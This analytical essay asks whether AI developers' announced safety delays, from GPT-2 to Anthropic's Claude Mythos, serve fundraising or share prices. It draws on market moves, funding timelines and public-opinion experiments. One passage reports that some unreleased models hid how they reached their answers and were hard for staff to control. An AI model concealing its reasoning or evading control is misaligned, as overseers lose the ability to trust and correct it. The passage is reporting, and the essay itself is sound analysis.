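On 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* for the view that AI was becoming more powerful much faster than people were learning to control it. Anthropic's shares fell below the IPO price that morning, although the article should have been good news for the company if investors generally rewarded claims that a model was too dangerous to release.

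The report may not have caused the fall. The day before, Anthropic had already missed a rally in AI shares. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) also mentions a new filing showing that Dario Amodei had sold about 3.37 million shares. This probably wasn't news to careful investors, however alarming it sounds, because the number is almost exactly one-seventh of the shares that Anthropic's seven founders had already said they would sell in the IPO.

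The staff's warning also differed from Anthropic's warning about Mythos. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Axios reported that some models had hidden how they reached their answers and that staff sometimes found them impossible to control. Customers will pay for a model that is very good at finding software flaws, but few want one that deceives its users. Members of Congress also called for more oversight. Investors could therefore have believed all the claims about the models' power and still thought the company was worth less.

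Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly and said they were a precaution, not a response to a particular incident. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

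This is the closest so far to a direct test of the critics' second step, and at first sight it supports them. The rise added roughly $195 billion to Anthropic's market value. If the delay accounted for even a tenth of that, it added more than Anthropic's entire third-quarter revenue. Companies usually lose value when they announce product delays.

But journalists explained the rise differently. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, connected it with the pause. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributed it mostly to rumours of a breakthrough in encryption, which grew when Reuters reported that day that Anthropic was planning an announcement on the subject. MSCI was also due to add Anthropic to its main share indices at the close of trading, so funds that copy those indices had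 to buy the shares. The shares had already risen about 24% from their 25 November low before Amodei published anything.

The encryption explanation seems more likely to account for most of the rise, because the shares rose again on 3 December after more encryption news but no new delay. This explanation still partly supports the critics, since a discovery that could weaken encryption is both frightening and impressive, and investors may have been rewarding Anthropic for something dangerous. But they could do so without caring whether it withheld a model.

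Investors may also have liked the pause for reasons unrelated to the model's power. They might have thought it made an expensive accident or a harsh new law less likely. The pause also applied only to future models, so Anthropic could keep selling its existing ones.

One share sale counts slightly against the idea that Anthropic planned the announcement to raise its share price. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* reports that Krishna Rao, the company's chief financial officer, sold 830,000 shares on 27 November at an average of $90.60. At the next trading day's closing price, they would have been worth about $13 million more. Rao presumably knew the announcement was coming and apparently didn't wait for it. But executives often schedule sales well in advance, and if Rao did, the timing isn't evidence of what Rao expected.

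By 4 December Anthropic's shares were about 52% above the IPO price. They had moved by 8% or more on at least four of their first eleven trading days, so even a 15.9% rise was less unusual for them than for shares in most large companies.

### How warnings change readers' views

Researchers can separate the effect of a text from the effects of other events by randomly assigning people different texts to read. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

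The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. This counts against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. The result also shows that even a headline can change how dangerous people think AI is, and critics who say warnings work as advertising rely on such an effect.

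Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how the public sees it. Critics often say that such language exaggerates what models can do. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The study also used similar pairs of texts about recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch.

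The researchers had 815 responses after excluding people who did badly on a reading test. The human-sounding language made little or no difference to people's views on who is responsible for harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works or whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues caution that small effects could still build up over years of reading such language.

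Of the 815 participants, 97 had instead read articles about catastrophic dangers, one of which compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views changed substantially, and they began to describe AI in more human terms. The researchers included this group mainly to check that their survey could detect a change. The articles differed from the others in many ways, so the result doesn't show which part of a warning persuades people. But it suggests that a developer would influence readers more by calling its model dangerous than by saying it "thinks".

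Neither experiment included a question about what an AI company was worth. The closest question, in Hou and colleagues' survey, was whether AI would be as good as human doctors within 10 to 20 years. Someone who becomes more afraid of AI may expect its makers to be very profitable, or may expect governments to shut them down. The participants were also members of the public with no money at stake.

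### The missing experiment

To test the critics' second step properly, researchers would have to show investors the same model, test results and company accounts, with and without a delay justified by safety. They would randomly vary whether each investor was told that the company would release the model immediately or in four months, and whether it had warned that the model was dangerous. They would then ask each investor what the company was worth, ideally paying them for good answers.

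The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | No safety warning | Safety warning |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | $1,000 billion | $1,005 billion |
| Four-month delay | $960 billion | $990 billion |

In this example, a company that has to delay its model anyway gains $30 billion by saying safety is the reason. But a company that could release immediately and say nothing loses $10 billion if it instead delays and cites safety. Investors would therefore give developers a reason to blame safety for unavoidable delays, but no reason to delay a finished model. For investors to reward unnecessary delays, the figure in the bottom right would have to be the highest in the table.

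Researchers could also show some investors only the headlines, to find out whether warnings mainly influence people who can't judge the evidence. No published study seems to have done any of this. Anthropic's shares may eventually provide a rougher test if the company delays some models for safety and others for ordinary technical reasons, and announces a few of those delays on days with no other important news.

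## Delays before 2026, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's open-weight model

Nobody has run that experiment, but developers were delaying model releases long before the public could buy Anthropic's shares. If developers delay releases to raise money, the delays should tend to come shortly before funding rounds, companies with plenty of cash should rarely delay, and no company should withhold a model without telling anyone.

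### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word of a text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue an opening sentence for a page or so. OpenAI admitted that it took a few tries to get a good sample and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, OpenAI said it would release a much smaller version and withhold the full model, its training data and its training code. It worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse in bulk.

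In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about "malicious applications". It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The announcement doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", but many people remember OpenAI describing GPT-2 that way, including Marcus, who traces the pattern of scares he describes back to this episode. *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) attributed the claim to OpenAI the day after the announcement, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called a similar headline overwrought.

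Still, the headlines had a basis in fact, since OpenAI did withhold the model for fear of misuse. The company also helped attract the coverage. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, recalls that it let selected news outlets try a demonstration version unavailable to others.

OpenAI said it also wanted AI researchers to discuss when they should publish their work, as biologists and security researchers already did, and it offered its own decision as a test case. It expected others could reproduce the model, but thought that withholding it would limit how many did so at first. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the decision in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He argued that if researchers ever built AGI, they would need many past examples of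 how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

In its charter, published nearly a year before it announced GPT-2, OpenAI had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, so it did not invent the policy for GPT-2. But if OpenAI wanted to test a publication norm, publicity was part of the purpose, because withholding the model in secret could not have started a public debate about the practice.

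### Critics and defenders in 2019

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Some complained that GPT-2 was nothing special, and others that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused the company of using the danger as clickbait. IEEE Spectrum also reported suggestions that OpenAI had exaggerated the model's power to promote itself.

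The digital rights group EFF was more worried that OpenAI's example would lead large private laboratories to think secrecy was acceptable. It wanted OpenAI to at least give academic researchers the full model. EFF's objection holds even if OpenAI was sincere about its safety concerns.

Other people supported the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered an open letter that had compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which society had survived. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so much on social media for facts. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had released its own text generator, Grover, in stages, so his doubts were evidently only about the publicity.

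### Nine months of releases

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it promised only to discuss its release strategy again within six months. It adopted staged release in May, so the "original staged release plan" it referred to in November came three months after the original announcement.

| Date in 2019 | Version of GPT-2 released | Share of full size | OpenAI's finances |
|---|---|---|---|
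| 14 February | 124 million weights | 8% | |
| 11 March | | | Announces a profit-making arm |
| May | 355 million weights | 23% | |
| 22 July | | | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| August | 774 million weights | 50% | |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion weights | 100% | |

Meanwhile, OpenAI gave the larger versions to outside researchers. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for causes such as white supremacy and jihadism.

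OpenAI also built a program that detected the full model's text about 95% of the time, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 1% of a million articles, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of both the GPT-2 articles and the human ones. It would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 GPT-2 articles, but also 49,500 that people wrote, so about five out of six flagged articles would be human-written. In August, OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

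GPT-2 could deceive people, and defenders had no reliable way to spot its output, yet hardly anyone seems to have misused it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, says the company monitored online forums and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no clear case of anyone doing so. Most of those people seemed to lack the necessary skills. The report attributes their interest to press coverage of the February announcement. If that is right, OpenAI's publicity brought the model to the attention of some of the people the company was worried about.

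The monitoring could not rule out misuse, because a government's propaganda agency would be unlikely to discuss its plans on a public forum. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. It also reported that readers had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the half-size version, which had been public since August. The full release therefore added little to whatever danger the smaller model already posed.

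By then others could also build the model themselves. More than five groups told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate from Brown University, helped publish a full-size copy that cost about $50,000 in computing. Cohen argued that withholding the original slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting the text they generated.

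OpenAI was broadly right about the technology in 2019 but too worried about GPT-2. The danger it described eventually appeared with much better models. In May 2024 the company reported that groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its newer models in covert propaganda campaigns, though none seemed to have gained a large audience.

### OpenAI's search for money in 2019

OpenAI announced its profit-making arm 25 days after it announced GPT-2. OpenAI (2019) said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing, staff and supercomputers, and that a non-profit could not easily raise so much. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, and OpenAI (2019) said the money would support its work on AGI. At that point, the largest version of GPT-2 available to the public was about a quarter of full size.

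OpenAI had already needed money for at least a year, though the timing fits the critics' argument that it delayed GPT-2 to attract investors. Fortune (2019) reports that Elon Musk, its biggest initial donor, had reduced his commitment in early 2018, and that OpenAI was struggling to compete with laboratories whose parent companies owned cloud computing businesses. The new arm already had investors when OpenAI announced it, including Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, so negotiations had probably begun before newspapers covered GPT-2.

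An internal Microsoft email gives some idea of why the company invested. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote it in June 2019, and it became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott was very worried that Microsoft had fallen years behind in training large models, and described how long its engineers had taken to reproduce a language model that Google had already published. The public parts of the email are about this gap, and contain no sign that a frightening announcement had impressed anyone. GPT-2's results may well have helped persuade Microsoft, but they would have done so even if OpenAI had released the model immediately.

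OpenAI was not selling any products in 2019, so withholding GPT-2 cost it no revenue and should have given investors little information about the model. The published test scores, which beat previous records on a range of language tasks, were much better evidence of what OpenAI could do.

### The Claude that Anthropic kept to itself

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and did not release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November that year, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Anthropic put Claude on sale on 14 March 2023, nearly a year after training the first version.

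On 8 March 2023, six days before launching Claude, Anthropic disclosed in an essay about its approach to safety that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of deploying it. It wrote that it was now willing to release Claude because the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. According to a longer account in *Time* magazine in May 2024, Anthropic made the decision in the summer of 2022, and Dario Amodei feared that releasing Claude would set off a dangerous race between AI companies.

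Anthropic's delay is the hardest case for the critics to explain. Three people who had helped write the GPT-2 announcement were now at the company, but this time there was no scare or hype. Anthropic published research papers on its experiments with AI assistants, so specialists could tell that it had one, but it did not tell the public that it was holding back a product for safety. By waiting, it probably gave up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot.

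Anthropic may have had other reasons for the delay. It was a small research company that had never served millions of customers, and in mid-2022 nobody knew how popular chatbots would become. The response to ChatGPT surprised even OpenAI. Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less than it was, which would make the decision a smaller sacrifice, though just as sincere. The public also has only Anthropic's word for why it waited, and the company came to benefit from the story. It was raising money again when it published the essay, and announced a $450 million round in May 2023.

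Investors might have known about Claude throughout the delay. Anthropic announced a $580 million round in April 2022, at about the time it finished training the model, and Google put in about $300 million within the following year. Anyone investing that much could have asked for a demonstration. Anthropic's public silence about the delay therefore doesn't rule out that it used Claude to impress investors, but it does suggest that the company could do so without frightening the public.

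OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 supports the same conclusion. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and only then said that it had spent the intervening months testing and improving it. Microsoft committed billions of dollars more to OpenAI in January 2023 and was running GPT-4 in its Bing search engine by February, so it had clearly learned about the model without a public warning.

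### Google's withheld models

Google withheld more models than either company, and did not need to raise money. In January 2020 it described a chatbot called Meena but did not offer a public demonstration, citing concerns about safety and bias. It presented a more advanced chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021, and began letting small groups of people try a limited version in August 2022. In May 2022 it published examples from Imagen, which generates pictures from written descriptions, but did not release the model, saying that people could misuse it and that it had learned stereotypes from its training data.

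Google proudly announced the models and said in the same papers and posts that it wasn't releasing them, but it didn't build a press campaign around the danger. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022, so Google had no funding round to promote. But its executives owned shares, and it wanted to attract researchers, who like to work where the best models are.

Google also had strong commercial reasons for caution. It earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, which a chatbot might replace, and each chatbot answer cost more to produce than an ordinary search. In December 2022 its managers told staff that Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up if a chatbot gave people false information. That concern was partly about safety and partly about business, and the managers may not have distinguished between the two.

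Delaying LaMDA's release proved expensive for Google. Two of its main developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 after failing to persuade Google to release their chatbot, and founded a rival, Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought them back. In February 2023, Google hurried to answer ChatGPT with its own chatbot, Bard. An advertisement showed Bard making a factual error, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The drop suggests that investors gave Google little credit for its earlier restraint.

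The harms that Google feared from image generators soon came from other companies' models. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion in August 2022, three months after Google described Imagen, and people used it and models based on it to make fake sexual images of real people. Google's caution was justified in this case, but it did not protect the public for long.

### OpenAI's voice tools

In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a program that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company had developed it in late 2022 and already used it for the preset voices in its products. It said it would not yet release the imitation tool widely because of the risk of misuse in an election year, and that it hoped to start a discussion about how to deploy such tools. This closely resembled its reasoning about GPT-2.

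The danger was real. Two months earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received automated calls in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. But whoever made the calls had used another company's voice tool, so OpenAI could provide little protection by withholding its own. The announcement made OpenAI look advanced and responsible, and it cost the company little because Voice Engine was never going to bring in much of its revenue. A year later OpenAI still had not released the tool generally, so it was at least not using the warning to promote an imminent launch.

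OpenAI gave several reasons for delaying ChatGPT's new voice mode. It demonstrated the feature in May 2024 and planned to offer it to a few customers in late June, then postponed this by a month. It said it needed to improve how the model detected and refused certain content, improve the experience for users, and prepare its computers to serve millions of people. It began the trial on 30 July and extended the feature to paying subscribers generally in September. In August it disclosed that during testing the model had occasionally started speaking in an imitation of the user's own voice. This safety problem would also have alarmed customers, so OpenAI would have had to fix it whatever its motives.

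### The open-weight model

In March 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June he postponed it until later in the summer because researchers had made an unexpected advance. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again, saying that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests before a release it could not reverse. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks late.

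The Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day of the second postponement, so some people suspected that OpenAI wanted time to catch up. That is possible, but three weeks is a short time to improve a finished model substantially, and it is a plausible length for a round of tests.

OpenAI did run serious tests, including training gpt-oss further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that on questions about the practical knowledge needed for dangerous biology, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Kimi K2 and an open model from DeepSeek did about as well. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could already do with open models, and went ahead.

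These results do not show whether the last three weeks of testing were necessary. Events after the release don't show it either, because OpenAI cannot see how people use a model on their own computers. The delay also cost the company almost no money, since it planned to give the model away.

### Did the delays follow fundraising?

| Delay | Did the developer announce it at the time? | Next known fundraising | Likely cost of waiting |
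|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Yes, prominently | $1 billion, five months later | No sales |
| Claude, spring 2022 | No | About $300 million, within a year | An early lead in chatbots |
| Google's models, 2020–2022 | Yes, with little emphasis | None needed | Staff and an early lead |
| Voice Engine, March 2024 | Yes, prominently | $6.6 billion, six months later | Few sales |
| ChatGPT's voice mode, June 2024 | Yes, after a public demonstration | The same $6.6 billion, three months later | A month of a new feature |
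| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Yes | $8.3 billion, three weeks later | No direct sales |

All four of OpenAI's announced delays came within about six months before it raised money. The timing could be a coincidence, because OpenAI raises money often. If it held one round a year, half of all dates would fall within the six months before a round, and the chance that four randomly timed delays would all do so is one in 16. The two voice delays preceded the same round, and counting them as one case raises the chance to one in eight. OpenAI's ordinary launches show the same pattern. It released its o1 model without a delay of this kind in September 2024, three weeks before a round that was the largest in the history of venture capital, according to Fortune (2024).

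The last column shows that the delays developers publicised most cost them little, while the one Anthropic kept quiet was probably the most expensive for a company of its size. Critics would expect this pattern if publicity were part of the purpose, but it would also be expected if developers were sincere, because caution is easier when it costs little. A company that has just made an expensive decision to wait may also not want to tell its rivals what it has.

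Another way to look for a link is to count how often a company mentions safety. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website for *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026). "Safe" and related words appeared 30 times in 2018, 121 times in 2019 and 27 times in 2020, then rose to 687 in 2024. The peaks match years in which OpenAI raised a lot of money. However, these are total counts, so they rise when the company publishes more, as it did after ChatGPT. In 2019 OpenAI published Safety Gym, a set of tools for training AI to avoid accidents, which probably accounts for many of that year's mentions.

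Six cases, four of them from one company, are far too few to estimate how often investors influence a delay. They do refute the claim that developers delay models only to raise money, because Google didn't need to raise any and Anthropic didn't advertise its delay. It remains possible that money encourages developers to publicise their delays.

### When the feared harm doesn't appear

Critics often cite GPT-2's harmless release as proof that OpenAI's warning was a stunt. OpenAI itself came close to disowning the warning in March 2025, when it wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. Nolan reports that Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release and later left the company, replied that nobody had based the decision on that expectation. Brundage accepted that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but argued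 that OpenAI could not have known this in February 2019.

The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. The announcement is about spam and fake news and doesn't mention a sudden leap to AGI, although Clark's remarks that summer show OpenAI saw GPT-2 partly as practice for AGI. Both sides also had something to defend in 2025. OpenAI was explaining why it now preferred to release models and learn from how people used them, while Brundage had co-written the announcement OpenAI was criticising.

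Suppose a developer delays five models in a row, each because it believes immediate release would carry a 10% chance of serious harm. If those estimates are right, there is a 59% chance that none of the five would have caused serious harm. Critics could then point to five apparent false alarms, even though the developer had a good reason for each delay.

A long run of false alarms should still make people trust the developer's estimates less. If it had delayed 50 models on the same grounds and none had caused harm, the 10% figure would be hard to believe, unless the delays had prevented the harm. But a developer can be sincere and badly wrong about risk. To show that OpenAI was insincere about GPT-2, critics would need evidence of what its staff believed in February 2019, such as messages in which they agreed that the model was harmless, and nobody has produced any.

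## Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos while preparing to sell shares, and the decision left a much fuller public record than OpenAI's decision about GPT-2. It is therefore the best case for testing the last two steps of the critics' argument, which are that developers act on what a warning could do for their valuation and that the safety reasons they give are false, exaggerated or incomplete. People have attributed the decision to the risk of cyberattacks, a shortage of chips, a desire for publicity before a share sale, and a wish for closer ties with large customers, and all of these explanations could be true at once.

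### From the leak to the public release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| March | Fortune reveals the model after a leak |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| May | Anthropic raises $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion |
| 1 June | Anthropic confidentially files for an IPO |
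| 2 June | Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, 63 days after the April announcement |
| 12 June | A US government order leads Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading |

The public first heard of Mythos by accident. Fortune found blog posts that mentioned the model in a publicly accessible collection of files (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). After that, Anthropic could no longer withhold the model silently, as it had the first Claude in 2022. But the posts already existed, so the company was evidently preparing to write about Mythos publicly anyway.

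Anthropic also shared Mythos Preview with partners before announcing it. On 7 April it wrote that many of them had already been using the model for several weeks. A company that wanted software makers to find and fix flaws in their software would start this way. But sharing the model early also let Anthropic include favourable comments from well-known companies in the announcement, so it doesn't rule out that Anthropic wanted publicity.

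Many journalists reported that Anthropic had called Mythos "too dangerous to release", but the phrase doesn't appear in the announcement. Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted customers to be able to use models of the same class safely and at scale. It planned to first develop safeguards that block the most dangerous requests, and to test those safeguards on a less risky Opus model.

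Anthropic had said from the start that it meant to release models of Mythos's class once it had safeguards, and Fable 5 was such a model. That answers part of a main complaint from critics such as Marcus, who mocked Anthropic for deciding "suddenly", two months after the panic, that Mythos was no longer too dangerous. Marcus could still fairly ask whether the safeguards were good enough, or whether the warning needed to be so alarming if nine weeks of work could deal with the problem.

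### What Glasswing offered

Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own programs and in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

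Examining a large program would cost $375 if Mythos read 10 million tokens and wrote 1 million, at Glasswing's prices of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. If about 50 organisations had shared the $100 million of free credits equally, each would have had $2 million, enough for more than 5,000 such jobs.

Anthropic valued the credits at $100 million, the price it would have charged for them. At its usual margin of about 85%, the computing would have cost it about $15 million. Even the full $100 million was little more than one day's sales at the rate Anthropic reported in April. It also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

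These sums are too small to show whether Anthropic was sincere, because they would have been reasonable for a security programme but also cheap for an advertising campaign. If withholding Mythos was expensive, it was because Anthropic gave up possible sales to everyone else.

Access later became less exclusive. In October, Anthropic expanded a separate verification programme, which security teams could apply to join, and moved Glasswing's members into one of its three levels of access. The programme covered ordinary Claude models with fewer restrictions as well as Mythos.

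### Misuse in cyberattacks

Anthropic said it withheld Claude Mythos so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had similar models. The announcement described three flaws that the software's makers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many other flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of the details. Outside experts disagree about how much these results proved, but Anthropic did make claims that people could check.

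Anthropic's actions in June are better evidence about its motives. Quartz (2026) reports that Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to organisations it had already approved, was the same model as Fable 5 with some of the cybersecurity safeguards removed. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

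A chip shortage can't explain why only approved organisations got Mythos 5, because it presumably needs about as much computing power as the unrestricted version. Anthropic also wasn't charging selected customers extra for a scarce product. It restricted only the version that was more useful to hackers, which fits its stated reason very well. A company could withhold such a version to keep its technology seeming dangerous, but it would have to turn away paying customers for a benefit that is hard to measure.

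The safeguards also made Fable less attractive. When a request concerned a high-risk subject such as biology or cybersecurity, the older Opus 4.8 usually answered instead. Anthropic said at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, admitted the safeguards might at first block some harmless requests.

Anthropic also acknowledged that keeping Fable users' data for 30 days hurt it with customers. Mowshowitz mentions the data policy among the reasons Anthropic did worse than some rivals in the third quarter. If that is right, Anthropic's caution harmed its business after the release as well as before it, though it may later gain from the data.

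The timing fits the safety explanation less well. Anthropic warned in April that defending the world's software might take years, yet it released Fable 27 days before its promised report on Glasswing was due. It justified the release by the quality of the safeguards and did not say that defenders had finished their repairs. Penn told Fortune that the company was "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Confidence in the safeguards is a sensible reason to release a model, but it makes the length of the delay depend on Anthropic's own work. Outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards needed nine weeks or the company had other reasons to launch in June.

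Marcus suggests that Anthropic might have needed a new product because companies had begun to limit how much their staff spent on AI. That could explain why it released Fable when it did, but it doesn't show that Anthropic invented the danger in April. Commercial pressure is more likely to make a company release a risky model too early than delay a harmless one.

### The cost of running Mythos

On the day of the announcement, the newsletter BEP Research argued that Anthropic was withholding Mythos mainly because it lacked hardware, and called the pricing page the most important document the company had published. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the cybersecurity start-up Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's concern about misuse but told Fortune that the company probably also lacked the chips to serve the model widely, since Anthropic had implied that Mythos was many times larger and more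 expensive than Opus.

The later history of the prices helps to test this:

| Model | Customers | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Glasswing participants, after their credits | $25 / $125 |
| Fable 5, June | Everyone | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5, June | Approved organisations | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5.2, later in 2026 | Approved organisations | $8 / $40 |

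Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the latest price. Opus 4.8, the next most advanced model when Fable came out, cost $5 and $25, half as much as Fable. Glasswing participants would therefore have paid five times the Opus price in April, while the public paid twice the Opus price in June.

A model's price doesn't show what it costs to run, but a company short of chips will want to earn as much as it can from each one. Suppose Mythos needed three times as many chips as Opus to process the same text. At five times the price of Opus, Mythos would have earned about two-thirds more per chip, so the shortage would have been a reason to sell it. If Mythos needed eight times as many chips, it would have earned more than a third less per chip, and Anthropic would have done better to keep selling Opus.

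The argument that Anthropic withheld Mythos to protect its income therefore holds only if Mythos needed more than five times as many chips as Opus, or was too expensive for most customers. By June, Anthropic was willing to sell a model of the same class to everyone for twice the price of Opus. It may have made the model much cheaper to run in the meantime, or accepted a lower profit to win customers. It may also have set the April price high simply because participants had few alternatives.

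Anthropic chose organisations responsible for important software and asked them to use the model for defensive work. Even a severe shortage doesn't explain that choice, because Anthropic could have sold a small amount of access to anyone willing to pay, with a waiting list or a limit on each customer's use.

Anthropic also handled a capacity shortage differently in June. Subscribers could use Fable at no extra charge until the 22nd, after which they would have to buy credits. Quartz reports that Anthropic intended to restore Fable to ordinary subscriptions once supply caught up with demand. The company was evidently willing to admit that it lacked capacity, and it knew how to ration a model without restricting it to selected organisations.

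This plan also supports part of the capacity argument. If Anthropic couldn't meet the demand for a cheaper model in June, it probably couldn't have met the demand for Mythos in April. But the shortage was partly a choice, since Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on training, research and its own use of Claude. It could have moved some chips from research to Mythos if selling the model had been important enough.

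A shortage of chips therefore probably made Anthropic more willing to wait. If so, its public explanation was incomplete. In April, the company wrote at length about attackers but did not give the shortage as a reason for restricting the model.

### Publicity before a share sale

Anthropic's managers must have known that investors would read the announcement. Newspapers were already reporting that the company was preparing for an IPO, and within two months it had raised $65 billion privately. Its valuation rose from about $380 billion before the announcement to $965 billion in May, a rise that Marcus treats as suspicious.

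Revenue growth explains most of that rise. Nolan's figures imply that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $19 billion to $30 billion in March alone, before the company announced Mythos. It was about $47 billion by the time of the May valuation. The old valuation was 20 times the February revenue figure and the new one was about 20 times the May figure, so investors were paying roughly the same amount for each dollar of revenue.

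Mythos may still have had an effect. Larger companies usually find it harder to keep growing at the same rate, so investors who pay the same multiple of revenue may have become more hopeful about Anthropic's future. The publicity may also have brought in customers for Anthropic's other models. But the jump in the valuation alone doesn't show that either happened.

The critics' story is financially plausible, even for a company with large sales, because a small rise in the share price could have made the delay profitable. If a general release would have increased Anthropic's sales by 10% over the 63 days, the company gave up about $0.8 billion, based on its average sales rate for the second quarter. The earlier owners gained about the same amount if the publicity raised the share price in the May round by 1.25%.

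However, Anthropic would also have attracted publicity by releasing Mythos, which it described as the highest-scoring model yet on various programming tests. Nobody has produced evidence that the delay impressed investors more than a release would have, or that Anthropic expected it to.

The later dates fit the publicity explanation poorly. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for an IPO. Eight days later it released Fable, more than five months before the public could buy its shares. If Anthropic had thought scarcity impressed investors, it could have kept the whole class of models off the market until the IPO. Penn said Anthropic had wanted to make the model generally available as soon as it safely could.

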